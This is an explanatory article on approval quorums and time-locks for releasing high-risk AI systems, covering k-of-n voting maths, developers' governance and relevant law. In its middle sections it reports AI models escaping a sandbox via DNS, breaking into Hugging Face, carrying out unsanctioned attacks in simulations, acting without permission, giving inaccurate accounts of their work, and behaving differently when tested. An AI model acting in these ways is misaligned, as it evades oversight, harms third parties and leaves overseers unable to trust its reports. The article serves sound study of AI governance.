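# Approval quorums and mandatory time-locks for deploying high-risk AI systems

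## What approval quorums and time-locks are, and what they guard against

An approval quorum with a time-lock is a rule that lets a developer deploy a high-risk AI system only after several independent people or bodies have agreed, at least some of them from outside the company, and only after a fixed number of days has passed. The rule borrows from older practice in weapons handling, banking and cryptography. It is meant for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model), which a company cannot recall.

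In a hypothetical case, the chief executive of an AI company has to decide on a Thursday evening whether to release a new model on Monday. The launch event is already scheduled, and a rival released something comparable last week. The testing team has reported one unexplained result: in a few runs of a cyberattack exercise, the model got further than anyone expected. The team would like another week to find out why. The chief executive asks whether the result is probably noise, is told "probably", and approves the release for Monday, when the model goes out.

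Under a 4-of-5 rule with a 14-day wait, the same company would need approval from four of five parties: the chief executive, the head of safety, the head of security, an outside testing organisation and a government institute. The three insiders cannot release the model by themselves, so at least one outsider has to read the report and decide whether the unresolved result matters. If the testing organisation agrees that it is probably noise, its approval is the fourth and starts the wait, even though the institute has not answered. Any approver can withdraw until the wait ends. On the sixth day the testing team finishes its rerun, which confirms the result. The head of safety withdraws, leaving three approvals, and the launch stops.

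The rerun might equally have found a bug in the exercise, and the company would then have delayed a sound model by two weeks. Letting through a system that should have been stopped is a false approval, and stopping or delaying a sound one is a false rejection. Every version of the rule reduces false approvals but increases false rejections.

### The terms

A quorum ordinarily means the number of members who must attend a meeting before it can vote. If a board has a quorum of five and five members attend, they can pass a motion by three votes to two. An approval quorum is instead a rule that at least *k* of *n* named approvers must agree, written *k*-of-*n*, where *k* is the threshold. Technical writing uses the word both ways. In *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for certifying actions in AI infrastructure, the quorum is the group of validators picked to vote, and a separate threshold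 of weighted approvals rises with the risk of the action. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) uses "quorum threshold" for the number of approvals. A policy that requires "a quorum of four" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether four people must attend or four must agree.

A blocking minority is the smallest group whose refusal stops the action, which is *n* − *k* + 1 approvers, or two in the 4-of-5 case. A veto is stronger because it lets one named approver stop the action however the others vote. In *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, a proposal fails if any veto-holder rejects it or if rejections reach a set number. It passes if neither happens and approvals reach the threshold. Any other result is escalated. With five approvers, a threshold of four and a rejection limit of two, a result of three approvals, one refusal and one silence neither passes nor fails. If one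 executive then decides, the threshold has in effect dropped to one. The plain *k*-of-*n* rule avoids this by treating silence as the absence of approval, but it lets a slow approver delay the action.

A time-lock is a fixed minimum wait before anyone may carry out an action, and no one can shorten it alone. An emergency path is an exception that allows faster action or fewer approvals in circumstances defined beforehand, such as when attackers are already using a flaw and a fix needs to ship.

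### Five ways a release decision goes wrong

The rule answers several different worries, and a design that handles one can do nothing for another.

The simplest risk is one person's mistake, as when the chief executive in the example misjudged a test result in good faith. A threshold guards against this because several people would have to make the same error before it reached the public. How much protection it gives depends on how likely the approvers are to err independently. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* accounts for this when selecting voters. Its procedure adds a validator only if the correlation between that validator's failures and those of each member already chosen stays under a cap, which tightens as the risk rises. Five approvers who all read the same two-page summary would probably fail such a test.

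Abuse of power looks similar from outside but requires stronger safeguards. In this case, the decision-maker knows the release is dangerous, or wants the system for private ends, and pushes it through anyway. The threshold forces that person to find accomplices, but it fails if they can fire anyone who refuses. The rule therefore requires external approvers, meaning people or bodies that the developer neither employs nor can dismiss at will.

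Quorums and time-locks also guard against stolen credentials. Under a 4-of-5 rule, an attacker who has taken over one approver's account must take over three more to release anything. The time-lock helps if every approval sends a notice to all the approvers, because someone who sees an approval in their name that they never gave has two weeks to object. Neither measure does much if all five approve through the same login system, since one break-in may then yield five votes. And neither stops an intruder who bypasses the release process and copies the weights directly.

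The fourth failure is an organisation's shared incentive to ship. It can occur without any mistake, dishonesty or stolen password. Everyone at the company stands to gain from release, so they read ambiguous evidence as favouring it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly distinguish organisational and competitive failures from misuse, because misuse can begin with a system that works as intended, while these failures grow out of unsafe deployment choices, fragmented responsibility or poor coordination. Adding approvers from inside the company does almost nothing to address the shared incentive, since they also stand to gain from release, for example through stock options.

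Developers admit to the pressure. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, attributed the change of approach in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, to a "collective action problem": the overall risk depends on what several developers do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, objected that no outsider had seen the original date and that Anthropic alone would judge when the safety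 work was finished. The blogger does believe that something moved, because the company also disclosed a delay in its stock-market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Requiring external approvers answers the complaint about who decides, but a company that waits while its rivals ship still loses ground, however independent its approvers are. Only a rule that also binds the rivals removes that pressure.

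The last problem is haste. Honest, independent and competent approvers may still have had the evidence for only a day and a half. Adding more approvers doesn't give them more time, so guarding against haste requires a time-lock. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing windows on public record. The longest among recent models at the time was apparently for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, received access four weeks before the release and spent three of those weeks on active evaluation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which miclchen quotes, considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluation methods. Four weeks is 20 business days, so even the longest window only just met that minimum. A time-lock would make such a window compulsory,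 but it couldn't ensure that anyone used it well.

### Two meanings of "high-risk"

"High-risk AI" refers to different systems depending on who uses the term. In the EU's AI Act, it mostly depends on a system's purpose. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that Article 6 defines the category and Annex III lists uses that fall into it, but a listed system qualifies only if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. The duties for these systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law has since moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

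The other meaning concerns what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. According to UA.News, the testing that Amodei proposed in November 2026 still concentrates on biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, along with national security.

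Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act cover this second group separately, as general-purpose models with systemic risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) interprets these articles as requiring more than "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record. The risk must also be significant, arise specifically from those capabilities, and be prone to spread at scale along the chain of businesses that build on the model.

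Under the Act, a tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it has no dangerous capability, and a frontier model may match none of the listed uses. The argument for requiring several outside approvals and a wait of weeks rests mainly on frontier models, where one bad release could do severe and lasting harm. If five bodies had to approve every hiring tool, the paperwork would probably overwhelm them.

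Anderljung and colleagues' definition covers models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because much of what they propose has to happen before anyone knows whether a model has them. This matters for an approval rule because, if the rule applied only once a developer's own tests had found something dangerous, the developer would decide whether it applied. They also conceded that their definition was too imprecise for regulation and suggested the computing power used in training as a first filter.

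### What exactly gets approved

Developers deploy a model externally when they make it available to outside people or organisations, and internally when their own staff or systems use it for practical work, such as writing code. A model with dangerous capabilities also has them on the company's own servers, although public debate is usually about external release. Amodei's proposal, as UA.News describes it, would require a risk assessment before commercial release, before use inside the company and before each new training run. Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research towards more capable ones.

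Approvers also need to know which version of a model they are approving. Training continuously changes a model's weights, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one moment. In one of the disclosures that miclchen collected, outside groups tested a February 2024 checkpoint of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks". If a developer keeps training the model after the tests, the released version will differ slightly from the one they tested. So an approval has to name a checkpoint, and the rule has to specify how much the model can change before it needs approval again.

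### Older versions of the rule, and a survey from 2023

Nuclear forces have long applied a two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon or its critical controls. Each of the two must know the procedure well enough to notice when the other departs from it. Banks have a similar rule called dual control, under which one employee enters a large payment and a second releases it. Bank vaults may also have a time lock, which keeps the door shut until a set hour even for someone who has the combination. In cryptocurrency, a multi-signature wallet releases funds only when a transaction has been signed with, say, three of five private keys.

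These are good precedents for dealing with thieves and rogue insiders, but less useful for decisions that depend on judgement. The second bank clerk mostly checks that a payment is authorised and correct, whereas someone approving an AI release has to weigh incomplete evidence about what a new system might do.

By 2023 the idea had at least been recommended to AI developers. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 replied, about half of them from such laboratories. One optional statement, headed "Dual control", was that at least two people should make critical decisions in development and deployment,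 such as promoting a model to production. Of the 38 who answered it, 32 (84.2%) agreed, 20 strongly and 12 somewhat. One disagreed, two were neutral and three did not know.

Respondents agreed with nearly every statement, so this support is weaker than it sounds. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85.2%, about the same as for dual control. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. The two reviewers in the *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* rated the survey highly, but they also raised concerns about sampling bias and the gap between agreeing with a practice in the abstract and carrying it out.

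Agreement in the survey varied by practice. 98% of respondents supported third-party audits before deployment, while 59% supported letting researchers from rival laboratories examine a model before deployment and 15.4% opposed it. Of the 36 who answered on treating internal deployment like external deployment, 77.8% agreed, but half of the 36 chose the milder "somewhat agree". On repeating the risk assessment after a significant update, 80.4% agreed and 13.7% disagreed, among the highest levels of dissent in the survey.

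The dual-control statement is also much weaker than an approval quorum. Two people on the same team would satisfy it, and Schuett and colleagues discussed it under information security, alongside protection against espionage. One respondent, asked what was missing, suggested something closer to a quorum, with controls to stop any single person or group from deploying an advanced system that governance bodies had found potentially harmful or illegal. None of the 50 statements proposed a fixed wait before release. The closest, which 92.2% supported, was a pause in development that would start only after someone found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

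## Which steps need approval, and who approves them now

The chief executive in the earlier example made a single decision, just before a public launch. By then the company had trained the model, its engineers had probably worked with it for weeks, and a few customers may have had access to it. Any of these steps could have caused harm, and an approval rule that covered only the launch would have come too late to prevent it.

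OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). In the research stage, it trains and tests the model inside sandboxes, closed environments that limit what the model can reach. A model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. These stages are too broad for an approval rule, because external deployment covers both a trial with ten customers, which a company can end in an afternoon, and the publication of the weights, which is irreversible.

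### What can go wrong at each step

An unfinished model can affect other people's computers even though nobody outside the company can use it, and the developer can't undo those effects by stopping the training run and deleting the weights. On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training exploited a flaw in the handling of DNS, the internet's address system, and contacted a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours more. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days.

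Refusing a training run costs least before it starts, because the company hasn't yet spent the money, but at that point there is no model to test. Approvers can judge only the plan: how the company will contain the model, who will watch it and who can stop it. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the DNS incident, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally these would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those that aviation and nuclear engineers write. OpenAI called that standard aspirational and was still writing the framework for it.

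By November, OpenAI had gone further. It now requires an approved safety case for every research task in which a model acts as an agent, taking actions by itself, according to The Insider's Russian report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The software that runs the model also requests permission from a central service, Control Room, before it produces any output. Once someone decides to intervene, output stops within 35 seconds. That would have shortened the September incident considerably, but only the part after someone decided to intervene.

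Internal deployment gives a model access to more data and systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can connect a model to the open internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, and that the company worries about data leaks and evasion of security limits. The company can withdraw access quickly, but doing so doesn't recover leaked data, and any faulty code the model wrote remains in the company's systems until somebody finds the fault.

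Outside testers may not examine a model until after it has been deployed internally. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection of developers' answers to a safety questionnaire, one company reported that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal deployment. Another answered "partial", saying that outsiders had completed their tests on cyber-offence, scheming (the covert pursuit of a model's own aims) and situational awareness beforehand. These are self-reports, but they show that a rule tied to public release can leave a model in daily use for some time before any outsider has examined it.

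Using a model to build its successor needs separate treatment from other internal uses. A system that writes training code or grades a successor's answers can pass on its own faults. The company can discard a bad successor if it notices the fault. If it doesn't, later generations inherit the fault, and the company may have to discard several models once someone finds it. OpenAI has warned that people could lose practical control over development if AI does more of the research, as reported in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It added that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. Models take on this work gradually, which makes a rule hard to write. An engineer who asks a model to fix a training script is already using it to build its successor, so the rule has to define which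 tasks need approval, or how much of the work a model can do without it. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at this step.

Limited external access is fairly easy to reverse because the developer knows who has an account and can close it, although customers keep whatever the model has already produced, including any attack code. A closed trial also gives approvers evidence that they can't get from laboratory tests. But a trial can grow from ten companies to a thousand without anyone having decided on a general release, so an approval for this step should name the users or set a maximum number.

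After a general release, the developer can still switch the model off, but by then other businesses have built products on it and there is much more pressure not to withdraw it. Publishing the weights removes that option, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines and train away the safeguards. If a company will accept a demanding approval rule for only one step, publishing the weights is the best candidate because a mistake there lasts longest.

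### How a model can change without a new approval

Most systems keep changing after release, so a rule also needs a trigger, the condition that requires a new approval. If the trigger is badly chosen, a system can become very different from the version the approvers saw without needing a new approval.

Suppose a developer needs new approval only when an update scores more than 10% higher on a capability test than the version before it. The developer ships ten updates, each scoring 5% higher than the last. None triggers a review, yet the tenth scores 63% higher than the version that was originally approved (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). If the rule had compared each update with the last *approved* version, the second update would have triggered a review because it scored 10.25% higher.

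OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the EU, sets out when to update a model's safety report. A designer could easily copy the wording for an approval trigger. OpenAI updates the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its basis for accepting the risk. Further training that changes the model's capabilities, a riskier integration or a serious incident could do this. The company also reconsiders the report every six months, but sees no need to update it if capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer.

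Measuring change from the last update is sensible because small changes then add up. The exemption for a coming release is looser, since a developer that always has another model due in a few weeks could use it at every six-monthly check and leave the old report unrevised while people still use the old model. OpenAI also decides for itself what is material.

A numerical trigger leaves less to judgement. In December 2023, ETV Bharat reported, OpenAI promised to evaluate its models each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in method) doubled during training. A developer can see exactly where the threshold falls, so it can also stop just short of it.

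An AI system's capabilities can grow without any training. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that what a frontier system can do depends on its context, its prompts, the tools connected to it and the other software it interacts with. The risk from the same checkpoint changes when it gains a web browser, and changes again when it gains permission to spend money. An approval should therefore list the tools, permissions and group of users as well as the checkpoint.

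The worst kind of trigger is one that depends on the developer expecting danger. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, which requires roughly 20% extra computing. Someone still has to compare each new model with Sol, but that is easier than judging whether it might break into another company.

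### Who decides at the developers

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. Safeguards must be in place before deployment for a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, and during development for one that reaches "Critical", whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

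In *k*-of-*n* terms, this is close to 1-of-1, because leadership's approval is enough and a warning from the advisory group doesn't stop a release by itself. When OpenAI created the group in 2023, it gave the board the right to reverse leadership's decisions. A release can still go ahead while a director is away, whereas it would have to wait if the rule required that director's vote.

OpenAI has described the arrangement several times, and the descriptions differ.

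| OpenAI's account | Who recommends | Who decides | Who oversees or can reverse | Any outsider with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, December 2023 (ETV Bharat) | Safety Advisory Group, which reviews all reports | Leadership | Board, which can reverse decisions | None named |
| *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 (OpenAI) | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership | Board's Safety and Security Committee | None named |
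| *Frontier Governance Framework*, 2026 (OpenAI) | Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts "as available and appropriate" | As in the *Preparedness Framework* | Board of OpenAI Ireland, for EU purposes | None named |
| *Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026 (OpenAI) | Safety Advisory Group, which "may" review determinations | Not named | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | None named |

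In 2023 the advisory group was to review every report and send it to leadership and the board at the same time. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. Taken literally, that wording makes review optional, so a model could advance a stage without the group seeing the case, and nobody could enforce a review. Perhaps this is only loose drafting in a blog post, and OpenAI had announced in August that it was rewriting the framework.

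The board committee is the closest to an external approver. In 2024, Quartz listed its members as Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor at Carnegie Mellon; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. All four had careers elsewhere, but they were also directors of the organisation whose products they reviewed, and their oversight role did not include a vote required before a release.

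How well these approvals work depends heavily on who prepares the evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed models for catastrophic risk. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Even by OpenAI's account, then, assessments of quite different dangers go through one executive. If the advisory group, leadership and the board committee all rely on those assessments, all three may miss the same risk.

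Outsiders serve as advisers and testers. OpenAI says it "may" ask independent experts whether a proposed deployment is safe, but doesn't commit to doing so. In December 2025 it announced a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders, according to a short Bloomberg item (Coulton, 2025). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has since given four evaluation organisations deep access to its models and systems, partly to meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety. These arrangements can improve the evidence, but they don't give anyone outside the company the power to delay a release.

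OpenAI uses something like a quorum to guard against theft. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval among the controls that protect unreleased weights. An engineer may therefore need a colleague's consent to access a model's weights, even though leadership can release the model on its own authority. The company evidently considers shared approval workable for this purpose.

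Safety policies across the industry are similarly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps such as pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

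Only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in any detail, and it scored 75% on that criterion. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned something similar and scored 25%, while the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good practices that it hasn't written down would score lower than those practices deserve. But written approval rules matter a great deal, because outsiders have little else to hold a company to.

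Some of this would be easy to fix, because a company can copy a competitor's rules on who decides. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found at any of the twelve. For governance the result was 75%, against a median of 20%, the widest gap of the four areas they examined. For analysing and evaluating risk it was only 39%, and nobody yet knows how to measure some of the dangers well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that the policies already share the relevant headings, including conditions for halting development, the timing of evaluations and accountability, but they still need to name the people who can refuse approval.

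### What the law requires

Laws covering frontier models regulate the developer's paperwork but let the developer decide whether to deploy. In the EU, a company can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models by signing the code of practice. Signatories must give their safety framework to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues explain. Responsibility for the risk stays inside the company. OpenAI, for example, has assigned it to OpenAI Ireland Limited, its provider in the EU, whose board provides oversight.

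California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that also covers internal deployment. A company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. In August 2026, ETV Bharat put OpenAI's annual revenue at about $40 billion, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes.

SB 53 could indirectly make a voluntary approval quorum binding. If a developer wrote a 4-of-5 rule into its published framework and then released a model with three approvals, it would have broken its own framework and could face the fine. A developer that had promised only to "consider" outside advice would run little risk of a fine, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification, although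 they do not attribute this to the law.

Elsewhere the AI Act does require outside approval and joint decisions, but for a different group of systems. Some biometric systems can go on sale only after assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products. Makers of most other high-risk systems on the Act's list of uses assess their own systems. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, Article 14(5) bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

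This is a statutory 2-of-2 quorum, and it suits its task well. Two people check one match, against evidence they can both see, before an action that could put the wrong person in a police cell. However, the requirement applies each time someone uses the system and doesn't address whether the system should be on the market. A model doesn't get an equivalent check just because it is a frontier model.

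Where no approval is required in advance, the state tends to act only after something has gone wrong. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit may make other companies more careful, but no approval requirement was in place to prevent those incidents.

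### Have the procedures changed any outcome?

Approvals that end in a release are hard to judge from outside. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* records that in 2024 the Safety and Security Committee reviewed the criteria OpenAI had used to assess whether o1 was fit to launch, along with the results of the safety tests. OpenAI released o1, but the release doesn't show whether the committee examined the case carefully and found it sound or had little choice but to approve it.

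GPT-6 Astra offers somewhat better evidence. In August 2026 OpenAI paused work on the model after finding that it might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin. The threshold predated the model, and reaching it changed the timetable. It is hard to tell how much the written rule contributed, because the Hugging Face breach only weeks earlier would have made any company nervous. The rule didn't stop OpenAI from releasing the model in September, even though OpenAI classed it as Critical. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had no vote on the release. On 28 September it reported that in simulations the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

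That same Monday, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. According to Mint, the model continued tasks without asking permission in internal tests, relied on external tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It had also improved in one respect, as it was less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off in which a more persistent model is more useful but also more likely to continue when it should stop to ask.

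OpenAI's process plainly changed the outcome here, apparently because of the tests and the willingness of people at the company to act on them. The decision had drawbacks for the company, since the announcement came a day before its developer conference and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, and the other reports give Jain's explanation and mention no vote by the advisory group or intervention by the board committee. The decision also came in a month when OpenAI had halted its own training and its chief executive had called for slower development, so it's much less certain that the same test results would have stopped a launch in a quieter year.

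Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it. He argued that governments should assess models and decide whether they are safe enough, because a company has strong financial reasons to release its best model, and competitors that are further behind have even stronger ones.

His argument is sound, but this case doesn't test it. An approval quorum limits a developer's power to release a model, not its power to hold one back, so OpenAI could have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the 4-of-5 rule without asking anybody. Outside approvers make a difference when the company wants to release a model and they don't, as might have happened with GPT-6 Astra if the institute's agreement had been required.

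A rule also has to deal with retrained versions of a rejected model. Jackson reports that OpenAI intends to keep using the shelved model's base model, the product of the first and broadest round of training, for future versions of GPT-6. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that the system cards for GPT-6.2, which describe the model's tests and safeguards, already cover agents that exceed their permissions and models that mislead users, the failings that stopped GPT-6.1. A responsible developer should retrain a rejected model and test it again, but this also allows a developer to keep adjusting the model until it passes, and OpenAI concedes that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. If a refusal applies only to one checkpoint, the company can return a week later with a slightly different one. The rule should therefore require the approvers to see the earlier refusal,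 the reasons for it and every failed attempt since.

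## How many approvals to require

A 3-of-5 rule would have let the chief executive's launch go ahead even though the head of safety withdrew approval. If the rule had required all five approvals, the waiting period would not have started, because the government institute had not yet answered.

The best number of approvals to require depends on how often each approver is wrong, what share of submitted systems is unsafe, and how much worse a false approval is than a false rejection. The worked example below uses illustrative inputs, not measurements of real approvers.

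### From individual errors to group errors

In his jury theorem, published in 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if each voter is independently right more than half the time, a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group is, and almost certain to be right with enough voters. Three voters who are each right 80% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 89.6% of the time, and five do so 94.2% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

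Condorcet considered only majority votes and treated both kinds of mistake alike. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, dropped both restrictions. They modelled a committee that accepts projects by a *k*-of-*n* rule, and they let members err at one rate on good projects and at another on bad ones. If each member independently approves with probability *p*, the chance that the committee accepts is

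P(at least *k* approvals) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members out of *n*. For the rate of false approval, *p* is the chance that one approver passes an unsafe system. For the rate of false rejection, *p* is the chance that one approver passes a safe system, and the result is subtracted from 1.

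Suppose each of five approvers independently approves an unsafe system with probability 0.2. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the system passes if exactly four or all five approve it. The chance that four particular people approve and the fifth refuses is 0.2^4 × 0.8 = 0.00128. Any of the five could be the one who refuses, so the chance of exactly four approvals is 5 × 0.00128 = 0.0064. The chance of five approvals is 0.2^5 = 0.00032. The total chance that the unsafe system passes is 0.00672, or about 0.67%.

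A single approver would pass 20% of unsafe systems, so the 4-of-5 rule cuts false approvals by a factor of about 30. It also stops 8.1% of safe systems, slightly fewer than the 10% a single approver would stop. Requiring all five approvals would pass only 0.03% of unsafe systems but stop 41% of safe ones.

### Choosing the threshold by expected loss

Since a higher threshold always trades one error for the other, the designer has to decide how bad each is. Suppose that 10% of submitted systems are unsafe, that a false approval costs 100 units and that a false rejection costs 1. The expected loss for each submitted system is then

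0.1 × 100 × (rate of false approval) + 0.9 × 1 × (rate of false rejection).

| Rule (illustrative inputs) | False approval | False rejection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 67% | 0.001% | 6.72 |
| 2-of-5 | 26% | 0.05% | 2.63 |
| 3-of-5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.59 |
| 4-of-5 | 0.67% | 8.1% | 0.14 |
| 5-of-5 | 0.03% | 41% | 0.37 |

The 4-of-5 rule has the lowest loss. Moving from 4-of-5 to 5-of-5 changes the outcome only for systems that get exactly four approvals. About 461 of these are safe for each unsafe one, so holding them all back would do more harm than good if releasing an unsafe system is only 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one. Moving from 3-of-5 to 4-of-5 affects systems with exactly three approvals, and holding those back is well worth it because only about 13 are safe for each unsafe one.

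It follows that 4-of-5 is the best rule whenever a false approval costs between about 13 and 461 times as much as a false rejection. Sah and Stiglitz derived the general condition. Let *q* be the chance that an approver passes a safe system divided by the chance of passing an unsafe one (0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5), and let *r* be the same ratio for refusals (0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125). Let β be the total stake in unsafe systems divided by the total stake in safe ones (0.1 × 100 / 0.9 × 1, or about 11.1). The best threshold short of unanimity is the *k* for which

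*r*^(*n* − *k*) × *q*^*k* > β > *r*^(*n* − *k* + 1) × *q*^(*k* − 1).

With *k* = 4 and *n* = 5, this becomes 51.3 > 11.1 > 1.4, which is true.

The wide range from 13 to 461 is useful because nobody can measure exactly how much harm a bad release would do. But some people would choose a figure outside it. If a false approval could contribute to a catastrophe, 1,000 might be more reasonable than 100, and 5-of-5 would then have a lower loss than 4-of-5 (0.40 against 0.75). Appointing two more approvers and requiring six of the seven would be better still, reducing the loss to 0.17. Someone who wants unanimity because the stakes are high should consider a larger group first.

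The best threshold also depends on the share of submitted systems that are unsafe. Sah and Stiglitz found that a committee facing a worse set of projects should require more approvals. With the original costs, 3-of-5 is best if only 1% of systems are unsafe, and 5-of-5 is best if half are. This is a reason to vary the threshold by step. A small update to a model that has been in use for months probably needs fewer approvals than publishing a new model's weights, where a mistake also does more harm.

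Adding approvers without raising the threshold weakens a rule. If the company appoints a sixth approver but still requires four approvals, the false approval rate rises from 0.67% to 1.7%, because an unsafe system has more chances to collect four. Sah and Stiglitz showed that the best threshold rises with the size of the committee, though by less than the number of members added. Here the best rule for seven approvers is 5-of-7, which halves the loss to 0.07. The two extra reviews would be worthwhile only if together they cost less than about 7% of the loss from a false rejection.

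A company could reduce the number of reviews by having approvers review a system one after another and stopping at the first refusal. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy, and it accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee. In a five-level hierarchy, an unsafe system would get 1.25 reviews on average and a safe one 4.1, whereas a committee always carries out five. However, reviewing in sequence is slower. If each review takes a week, a system that passes all five would take five weeks to approve.

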